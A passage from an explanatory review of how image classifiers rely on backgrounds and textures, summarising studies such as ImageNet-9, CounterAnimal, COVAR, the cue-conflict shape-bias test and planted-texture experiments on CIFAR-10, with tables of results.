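The networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, and did about as well on the original photographs. A little of this accuracy may come from the covered rectangle, because its size indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on background-only images.

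Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same, the control set, minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. It was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on just the nine classes (using a larger set of photographs). For each kind of network, the table lists the least accurate, the most accurate and the ResNet-50.

| Network | Background only (Only-BG-T) | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
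|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, least accurate | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, most accurate | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| Nine classes, least accurate | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
| Nine classes, ResNet-50 | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Nine classes, most accurate | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

A smaller gap doesn't always mean fewer mistakes on misleading backgrounds. The two ResNet-50s scored almost the same on Mixed-Rand (76.3% and 75.6%). Their gaps differ because the nine-class network scored much higher when the background belonged to the right class.

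Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the gap. One possibility was that a network has to use features of the dog itself to tell 116 breeds apart. They tested this by training on the same pictures with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, but the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. Varying the number of training images sixteenfold made no noticeable difference.

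More accurate networks were generally better at using backgrounds and less affected when the backgrounds changed. These findings are compatible because they come from different tests. The background-only test measures how well a network can classify an image from the scene alone. The gap measures how much the scene changes the answer when the object is visible, and a network that recognises the object better can rely less on the scene.

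In the study, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the network assign the image to the background's class. This is a worst case, found by searching. If 1,000 backgrounds each had an independent 0.2% chance of fooling the network on a given object, at least one would succeed for about 86% of objects, even though a randomly chosen background would almost never do so.

Some backgrounds had a much stronger effect, however. The most effective ones from insect pictures made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

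Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label. Compared with a network trained on the originals, it was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next. Its accuracy fell to about 15% on background-only images and varied by at most 3.8 points across the five versions that show the object. Removing the correlation between background and label from the training data thus removed most of the reliance on backgrounds, which is good evidence that the correlation caused it. However, the network was less accurate than the ordinary one on the original photographs.

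### Backgrounds that look blank

A classifier can identify the class from a background that shows no recognisable scene. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which Dhar and Shamir cut a blank-looking 20×20-pixel square from the corner of each image in several datasets. A network trained only on these squares could identify the person in Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. With Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images, the squares gave about 30.75% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

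The effect probably comes from how the pictures were taken. If each person sits for all their portraits in one session, small differences in lighting or camera noise could distinguish that person's pictures from others. The effect tends to be stronger in datasets photographed under controlled conditions than in those collected from the web. These results measure how predictive the blank areas are, not how much a network relies on them.

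### CLIP and CounterAnimal

Most of the networks described so far learned from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for text. Training makes each picture's embedding similar to its own caption's embedding and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

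CLIP does well on some of the older background tests. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.9% accuracy on Mixed-Rand for a large CLIP model, compared with 76.3% for the ResNet-50. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP models are more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models do better.

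Results on Waterbirds are more mixed. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP wasn't trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the association between birds and backgrounds elsewhere, presumably from the web.

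Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the model version. Rubinstein and colleagues report 83.6% for their large model, while Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report 51.3% for a smaller one trained on different data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the older tests may overstate CLIP's robustness, because researchers designed them around the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet. They built a new test, CounterAnimal, from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. For each species, they sorted the photographs by background and measured how accurately one CLIP model classified each group. They kept the species for which accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each of these species, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background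 in the "easy" set and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" set.

The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% in trees.

Wang and colleagues then tested many other models. In the table, ViT stands for vision transformer, the letter for the model's size (base, large or huge) and the number for the width of its tiles in pixels.

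| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the images | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B, strictly filtered | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
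| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data generally had smaller drops. Adding more data did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, the drop was 10.0 points for the ImageNet model and 14.4 to 20.9 points for the CLIP models.

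Wang and colleagues chose their images in a way that makes it hard to compare CLIP with ImageNet models. They picked the backgrounds on which one CLIP model did best and worst, so a large drop in accuracy is expected for that model and for others that make similar mistakes. If they had started from an ImageNet network's mistakes, the comparison might have favoured CLIP. Their choice isn't a flaw for their purpose, because they wanted a test aimed at CLIP, but the results don't show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do in general.

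They also offer a theoretical reason to think that learning from captions gives no special protection. In a simplified linear version of CLIP, each picture and caption carries one object signal and one background signal. They proved that if the two are strongly correlated in training and the background signal is large enough, the model will do well on matching backgrounds and poorly on conflicting ones. (A background that fills most of the picture is a plausible case, since a cue's share of the pixels affects its availability.)

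For example, suppose the object signal has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the background signal has an average strength of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a nearly perfect correlation and plenty of data, their formula gives an accuracy of at least 97.7% on matching backgrounds and at most 34.5% on conflicting ones.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supported the theory. They placed objects on coloured backgrounds, pairing each class with a particular colour in 80% of the training images, and fine-tuned CLIP on these images. Training with captions made the model no more robust than training with labels, even when the captions named both the object and the background colour.

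### How much of the drop comes from the background

CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs can differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden by branches and have its wings folded, while one in the sky has them spread. Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy the background explains.

Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to cut out the animal, then placed it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. The large CLIP model's drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without any scenery. Scenery may not account for all of the other 6.5 points, because enlarging the animals could have helped more in the hard set if they were smaller there.

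In the same study, the CLIP variant AlphaCLIP received the animal's outline as an extra input, and its drop barely changed, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the background explanation because the background was still in the image.

The researchers used the correct label to decide which segment contained the animal, which may be a problem. When they instead used the confidence of several CLIP models in each segment, the drop was 8.8 points, so the label made little difference to the comparison. It mattered more on Mixed-Rand, where cutting out the object raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2% with the label but lowered it to 88.6% without it. Removing backgrounds is therefore more useful for studying a model than for improving one, at least until software can reliably identify which object matters.

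Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined individual mistakes. Their method groups similar picture tiles, hides one group at a time from the model and measures how much the match between picture and label weakens. They call a mistake background-driven if the most important regions lie mainly outside the animal.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background-driven share was similar, at 6.23% and 7.26%. If these are shares of the mistakes, as they appear to be, background-driven mistakes affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, for example by calling a jaguar a cheetah.

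This estimate is much lower than that of Rubinstein and colleagues, and is probably too low. The method assigns each mistake to either the animal or the background, but both can contribute. If CLIP relies mainly on a spotted cat but gives jaguar and cheetah similar scores, a little dry grass might determine which one it predicts. Agarwal and colleagues would count that as a mistake about the animal, even though removing the grass would correct it. Both estimates still attribute less than half of the drop to the background.

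### Controlled backgrounds in COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a more controlled test that varies the background behind the same object. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen, producing 33,000 pictures. Accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by an average of 23.78 points. Three classes showed little or no drop, and three others lost more than 50 points.

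The objects are the same in the original and edited pictures, which removes the main objection to CounterAnimal. But the 23.78-point drop is measured against unedited photographs, so it includes any damage from the editing. That damage can be large, since the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 14 points on Mixed-Same, where the class of the background hadn't changed. COVAR's own analysis of mistakes also suggests a smaller role for the background. The background-driven share was 15.6%, up from 6.7% on CounterAnimal, but confusions between similar classes were still more common.

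The researchers next altered the edited pictures in other ways, bringing the total to 396,000. Results for one large CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 trained on a filtered dataset called DataComp-1B, illustrate the difference between two of these changes:

| Pictures | Accuracy | Background-driven share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% |
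| New background, different object size | 32.6% | 30.2% |

Changing the viewpoint and changing the object's size reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but only changing the size made the model rely much more on the background. The researchers could not have distinguished these two failures from accuracy alone.

Across 18 CLIP-type models, accuracy on new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. Larger models were usually more accurate, mostly because they made fewer mistakes that were not background-driven. For instance, OpenAI's small ViT-B/32 misclassified 52.1% of the pictures, and 14.0% of those mistakes were background-driven. The very large ViT-bigG misclassified 38.4%, and 17.8% of those mistakes were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes were therefore almost as common in the larger model, affecting 6.8% of all pictures compared with 7.3% for ViT-B/32.

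Agarwal and colleagues suggest that smaller tiles reduce reliance on backgrounds. Among ViT-B models trained on DataComp-1B, the background-driven share was 23.6% with 32-pixel tiles and 14.2% with 16-pixel tiles. But in OpenAI's two ViT-B models, the share was slightly higher with 16-pixel tiles (15.6%) than with 32-pixel tiles (14.0%), so the effect may depend on the training data.

### Adding the object and the background

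Zaazou and Thomas found a pattern that may help to explain CLIP's sensitivity to backgrounds. They computed the embedding of an object alone, of a background alone and of a picture that combined them. Then they measured how closely the combined picture's embedding matched the sum of the other two:

S = cosine similarity(v_scene, v_object + v_background)

A score of 1 means the embedding of the combined picture points in the same direction as the sum. Across 300,000 combinations, the average score was about 0.8 for CLIP and 0.9 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type. It was between 0.63 and 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels, and between 0.64 and 0.73 for networks trained without labels or captions.

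If the embedding were exactly a sum, the object and background would contribute separately to the label. In an invented example, a positive total means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". A clear view of a landbird contributes −0.03 and a lake contributes +0.02, so the total is −0.01 and the model answers correctly. If the bird is harder to make out and contributes only −0.01, the lake raises the total to +0.01 and the model wrongly answers "waterbird". This would explain the COVAR result on object size if smaller objects also contribute less.

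The scores can also be high because CLIP's picture embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. If any two unrelated pictures had a similarity of 0.7, a picture would score 0.76 against the sum for an object and background it did not contain. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how tightly their embeddings cluster. The additive pattern shows that CLIP encodes the background, but it does not show that every classifier built on CLIP has to use it.

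Zaazou and Thomas used the pattern to design a training method. They paste an object onto many random backgrounds and average the embeddings from a frozen copy of the model. The object contributes the same thing each time, while the backgrounds average out to something shared by all classes. They then train the model to produce this average, which they call an anchor, whatever background the object appears on.

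After this background-invariant pre-training, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on Waterbirds, using both the standard version and a harder one in which every training bird had the matching background. The figures are worst-group accuracies for CLIP.

| Model under the linear classifier | 95% matched | 100% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Trained on the same pasted pictures with class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
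| Trained with anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The middle row is an important control. With fully matched data, training with labels on pictures with random backgrounds accounted for 47 of the 67 points gained, and the anchors added the other 20. This training is similar to what Xiao and colleagues did with Mixed-Rand. The birds and scenes used for pre-training came from the same two collections as Waterbirds, which should make the task easier.

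The improvement partly carried over to real photographs. On two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points over the original models. In a test with cars and trucks, it rose by 30 points even though the pre-training pictures included no trucks.

Zaazou and Thomas also replaced the anchors with two random targets, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. The model still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on pasted pictures, but only 11.7% in a test on real ones. It had apparently learned to ignore pasted backgrounds while losing much of its ability to recognise birds. A high score on a synthetic background test therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier recognises the object in ordinary photographs. The full method also makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds when that is the task.

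### When the background is legitimate evidence

These tests may penalise classifiers for using evidence sensibly, since habitat is real evidence about a bird. Xiao and colleagues accept that context can be useful, especially when an object is blurred. They tested a network on each photograph, on the background alone, and on the object against a random background. They found few photographs in which the background caused a mistake. In about 35% of photographs, the network was right about the original but wrong about the object on a random background. This figure overstates how often the network needed the original scene, since cutting out the object and adding a misleading background could also cause errors. On ordinary photographs, the background seems to have helped the network much more often than it hurt.

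The tests measure how a model's answers change with the background, but not how often such backgrounds will occur in use, which can greatly affect overall accuracy. With the CLIP figures for Waterbirds above, accuracy on waterbirds is 79.2% if half of them are on land, but 87.4% if only 5% are. Mixed-Rand is an extreme case, because it is as likely to put a fish on a background from a dog picture as on one from another fish picture. CounterAnimal's backgrounds are more realistic, but it contains only species for which the background seemed to matter, so its average drop can't be applied to animals in general.

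To estimate the harm from misleading backgrounds, a developer would need to know how often they will occur, how many additional mistakes they will cause and how serious those mistakes will be. Background tests help estimate the number of additional mistakes, but not their seriousness. For someone sorting holiday photographs, the harm may be small enough to ignore, and a network trained to disregard the background could even make more mistakes overall.

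Biologists often want to put camera traps in new places, where the scenery may differ from the training images. The animals they most want to find may also be the ones in unusual places. For example, if they want to know whether a forest species has spread to farmland, a classifier that relies on trees will tend to miss the animals that have moved.

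## Texture cues: recognising the surface instead of the shape

The effect of texture is harder to isolate than that of background, because an experimenter can replace the background without changing the object, whereas texture is part of the object. The best-known claim about texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), who concluded in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Researchers still disagree about whether their experiment supports that conclusion, partly because they define texture differently.

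### Definitions of texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that small samples from different parts of the region have similar statistics. An object's shape is the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline. By these definitions, a shelf packed with bottles is a texture, although each bottle has a shape.

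Burgert and colleagues count repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail as texture. They divide shape into global shape (the object's outline) and local shape (the form of its parts), and treat colour as a third feature. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a texture to repeat within patches of several sizes, and defines shape as geometric structure that does not repeat.

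These differences affect how one interprets an experiment. If a network classifies a surface made of small bottles as "bottle", Geirhos and colleagues count that as a texture decision, but Burgert and colleagues would say the network may have used local shape. A single scratch on a car door is fine surface detail, so Burgert and colleagues would count it as texture, but it would not be texture under a definition that requires repetition.

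### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly, and people recognised almost all of them too. When the researchers turned the objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never trained on such pictures, so they could have failed either because the texture was missing or because the pictures were unfamiliar.

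They therefore made more natural-looking pictures using style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface statistics of another. The cat with elephant skin was one result. They made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. Shape and texture agreed in 80 of these and conflicted in the other 1,200.

Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers translated ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. They then calculated

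shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither cue did not count.

| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to test whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the training data. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserves the large-scale shape but makes the texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The test images were made with a different style-transfer method, so the network could not have succeeded just by learning the quirks of one method. The original network had the same architecture,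 so the architecture cannot have forced it to rely on texture.

They also trained BagNets, variants of the ResNet-50 that process only small patches of the image and cannot relate distant patches. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
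|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Patches 9 pixels wide were enough for 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so small local patterns are highly predictive in ImageNet. A ResNet-50 has access to the whole picture, however, so it may also use other information.

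Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together, then fine-tuning on ordinary ones, raised top-1 ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also argued that recognising shape makes networks more robust to distortions such as noise and snow, but their results on a standard set of 15 distortions are less clear. Training on both kinds of picture cut the error score from 76.7 to 69.3, while training on stylised pictures alone gave a score of 77.3, even though that network had the 81% shape bias. Its lower accuracy on clean photographs may explain some of this, but a higher shape bias evidently does not guarantee better robustness.

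### From preferring texture to relying on it

The experiment measured which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. Concluding that networks rely on texture in ordinary photographs takes four further assumptions:

1. Each test image combines the texture of one category with the shape of another, and neither contains traces of the other cue.
2. The two cues are about equally easy to recognise.
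3. The score reflects the answers that the network really gives.
4. A network that follows texture in these images also depends on it in ordinary photographs.

Style transfer does not separate the cues cleanly. Burgert and colleagues show an image of a boat whose chair "texture" includes colour and recognisable bits of chair. Kim and colleagues found that the categories whose textures networks recognised well in the conflict images tended to be the same ones they recognised well by shape in silhouettes or edge drawings, which should not happen if the texture contains no shape.

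The cues also differ in strength. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, so a network that adds up evidence from every location gets more evidence of texture than of shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on conflict images with the background texture masked out. Shape-bias scores rose substantially across the models, although the models and the objects' shapes were unchanged. For ordinary networks, masking raised the score about as much as training on stylised images did. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment, where the networks' preference for texture was weaker when textures were cut to an object's outline instead of applied by style transfer.

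Imbalance between the cues may have affected the human results too. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict images, and they identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. The 95.9% preference for shape may therefore be partly due to people failing to identify the textures. In the original study, a separate group told to ignore shape and report texture still gave many shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people find shape hard to ignore, but people would also give shape answers if they could not recognise the textures. Burgert and colleagues add that the response icons showed outlines, which could have biased people towards shape.

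The shape bias score does not measure how often a model identifies either the shape or the texture. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Restricting answers to 16 categories also hides failures. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose three highest-scoring answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog". If "rabbit" is not a permitted category, the test records the answer as "cat".

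Across the convolutional networks tested, the highest-scoring label from the full set matched the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, so the network's actual answer usually matched neither cue. With the restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. This objection to restricting the labels matters less for the best-known result, because the ResNet-50's shape bias was 19% with the full set and 22% with the restricted one.

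### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues tested whether results from conflict images also hold for ordinary photographs by weakening one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They smoothed the texture with a filter, removed the colour, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3×3 grid disrupts global shape, and shuffling a 6×6 grid disrupts local shape as well. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows the share of accuracy that each observer kept.

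| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The squares in a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, large enough to preserve a patch of fur but small enough to cut through many of an animal's features. The basic ResNet-50 should have done much better on pictures divided this way if texture alone were enough for it. I think this is the best evidence against the strong form of the original claim.

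Comparing 79.5% with 27.6% is less informative because the two changes differ in strength. The smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, according to the researchers' scores. Removing all the texture might have lowered the network's performance much more.

Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. As a control, Burgert and colleagues took the lines of an 8×8 grid from shuffled pictures and drew them over unshuffled ones. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54.0%, compared with 6.9% for real shuffling. Nearly half of the loss could therefore come from the lines, although they also interrupt some contours. The lines affected ConvNeXtV2 much less. It kept 91.1% with the lines and 34.7% with real shuffling.

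Kim and colleagues object that this method does not fully account for low-level texture. The objection is fair because the filter leaves a lot of that texture behind, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some remains. Kim and colleagues also object to the method's use of ratios, but the ratio here compares a network's accuracy with and without a cue. It does not compare shape with texture, as the shape-bias score does.

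How much a network relies on texture, colour or shape also depends on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial photographs, medical images and everyday photographs. Smoothing the texture hurt performance most on the satellite and aerial photographs, where many classes are surfaces such as farmland. Removing colour hurt performance more on most of the medical datasets. Even within ImageNet, recognition of classes such as corn, zebra and stone wall depended unusually little on local shape.

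### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, a test that shows shape and texture in separate images so that they can't compete. It has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black. For the texture images, the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

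The test considers all of the network's labels and gives partial credit to a correct label that does not come first:

sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label)

If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias in the conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
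| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, a modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The BagNet result is a useful check because a network that processes only tiny patches should recognise textures but not shapes. The ordinary ResNet-50 recognised both about equally well. The modern recipe made it better at both, but the shape-bias score did not reflect this. Adversarial training, which uses images with small, deliberately misleading changes, more than tripled the shape bias but made the network slightly worse at recognising either cue alone.

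However, recognising a cue on its own is different from depending on it in a complete photograph, so REFINED-BIAS cannot settle which cues networks rely on either. Kim and colleagues also validated it against their own expectations. They predicted that four families of training methods would shift networks towards shape and that adversarial training would not. REFINED-BIAS gave all five predicted results, whereas the test by Burgert and colleagues did not show the expected shift after training designed to promote shape. This result counts against Burgert and colleagues' test only if the predictions were correct.

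The results also depend on the choice of categories. When the categories lacked a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected shifts was statistically significant, and adversarial training had a significant effect. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how networks recognise less distinctive objects.

### Recognising the arrangement of parts

Doshi and colleagues tested the use of shape differently, with picture puzzles made by an image generator. Each puzzle has 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model can tell the pictures apart only by how the pieces are arranged. The model gets credit only if it names both animals correctly, so with nine possible animals, guessing would succeed on 1 in 81 puzzles.

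A ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the 72 puzzles, and the BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 23.6%. SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on images with captions, solved 77.8%, although the two had similar accuracy on ImageNet. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the puzzle score. This training seems to make networks rely less on texture without much improving their ability to recognise how an object's parts fit together.

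Doshi and colleagues restricted how image tiles could exchange information in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. The puzzle score fell sharply when tiles in the middle layers could use only their close neighbours. Blocking the close neighbours instead had little effect. A supervised transformer with a low puzzle score depended less on distant tiles.

Across 86 models, the puzzle score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with resistance to misleading backgrounds in ImageNet-9 (0.76 versus 0.32). The models differ in many ways, so these correlations don't show that learning arrangements makes a model ignore the background.

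### What survives of the original claim

The conflict images still show that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks follow texture much more often than people do. The suppression experiment supports a weaker version of this contrast, since smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%. The change from 22% to 81% also remains good evidence that the preference depends on the training data.

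I think an ordinary ResNet-50 relies heavily on local patterns, including both texture and the shapes of small parts, and makes limited use of their overall arrangement. That would explain why it kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle but solved few of the puzzles. It can recognise contours without texture, and it does badly when shuffling breaks up local shape, so the evidence does not support the claim that these networks use texture instead of shape. The 22% figure does not measure the share of its ordinary decisions that depend on shape.

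### Planted textures

Nobody knows exactly how well texture predicts each label in ImageNet, but experimenters who add a texture to images can choose how strongly it correlates with the label. Nam and colleagues did this with the distortions in Corrupted CIFAR-10, and their network lost most of its accuracy at naming objects. A uniform distortion of the whole picture fits the definition of texture as stationary statistics, though it covers the background as well as the object.

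Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied how reliable a planted texture was and when in training it became reliable. They blended one of ten textures into each CIFAR-10 photograph. With probability p, the texture was the one assigned to the object's class, and otherwise it belonged to another class. For K classes, the information that the texture provides about the label is

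I = log₂ K + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, this is zero at p = 0.10 and 3.32 bits at p = 1, when the texture identifies the class with certainty.

In one experiment, simple classifiers were trained on the features of seven fixed representations, several of them from pretrained networks. The table gives averages, and its second column is calculated from the formula.

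| p in training | Information (bits) | I.i.d. accuracy | Accuracy when texture conflicts | Answers that follow the conflicting texture | Accuracy with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

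At p = 0.10, the 4.9% is about what we would expect if the classifiers did not use the texture and their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Classifiers trained at p = 0.75 predicted the conflicting texture's class six times as often, but with the texture removed they were almost as accurate as those trained at p = 0.10. They had learned to use the texture but kept nearly all their ability to recognise the object, so conflict and suppression tests can give different impressions of the same classifier.

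Some use of the texture was also reasonable, because when p is 0.75, the class that matches the texture is 27 times as likely as any other single class before one looks at the object.

The pattern held when Park and colleagues made the texture fainter or stronger, which changes its availability. With the faintest texture, accuracy on conflicting images was 70.4% after training at p = 0.10 and 28.2% at p = 1. With the strongest, the figures were 52.0% and 7.8%.

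To study timing, they trained two convolutional networks from start to finish. They varied p in the first phase, then fine-tuned every network in the second on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. Each table cell gives the accuracy on conflicting images, then the share of predictions that matched the texture.

| p in the first phase | Before fine-tuning | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
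|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% / 6.8% | 4.7% / 82.7% | 0.0% / 100% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% / 29.0% | 1.7% / 94.1% | 0.0% / 100% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% / 55.8% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0.0% / 100% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% / 74.7% | 0.2% / 99.4% | 0.0% / 100% |
| 1.00 | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 100% |

Training first on images with an unreliable texture cue delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. One pass through the new images removed most of the benefit, and 48 passes removed all of it. In similar experiments with textured digits, more of the benefit survived one pass. A small convolutional network that began with p = 0.25 still classified 63.3% of conflicting images correctly, compared with 12.5% for one that began with p = 0.75. When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained network, the correlation in the fine-tuning data could therefore matter more than what the network learned before.

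Lowering image quality did not help while the texture still predicted the class. Classifiers trained on degraded images with p = 1 followed the conflicting texture 77.3% of the time and were right only 5.6%.

### Training modelled on human visual development

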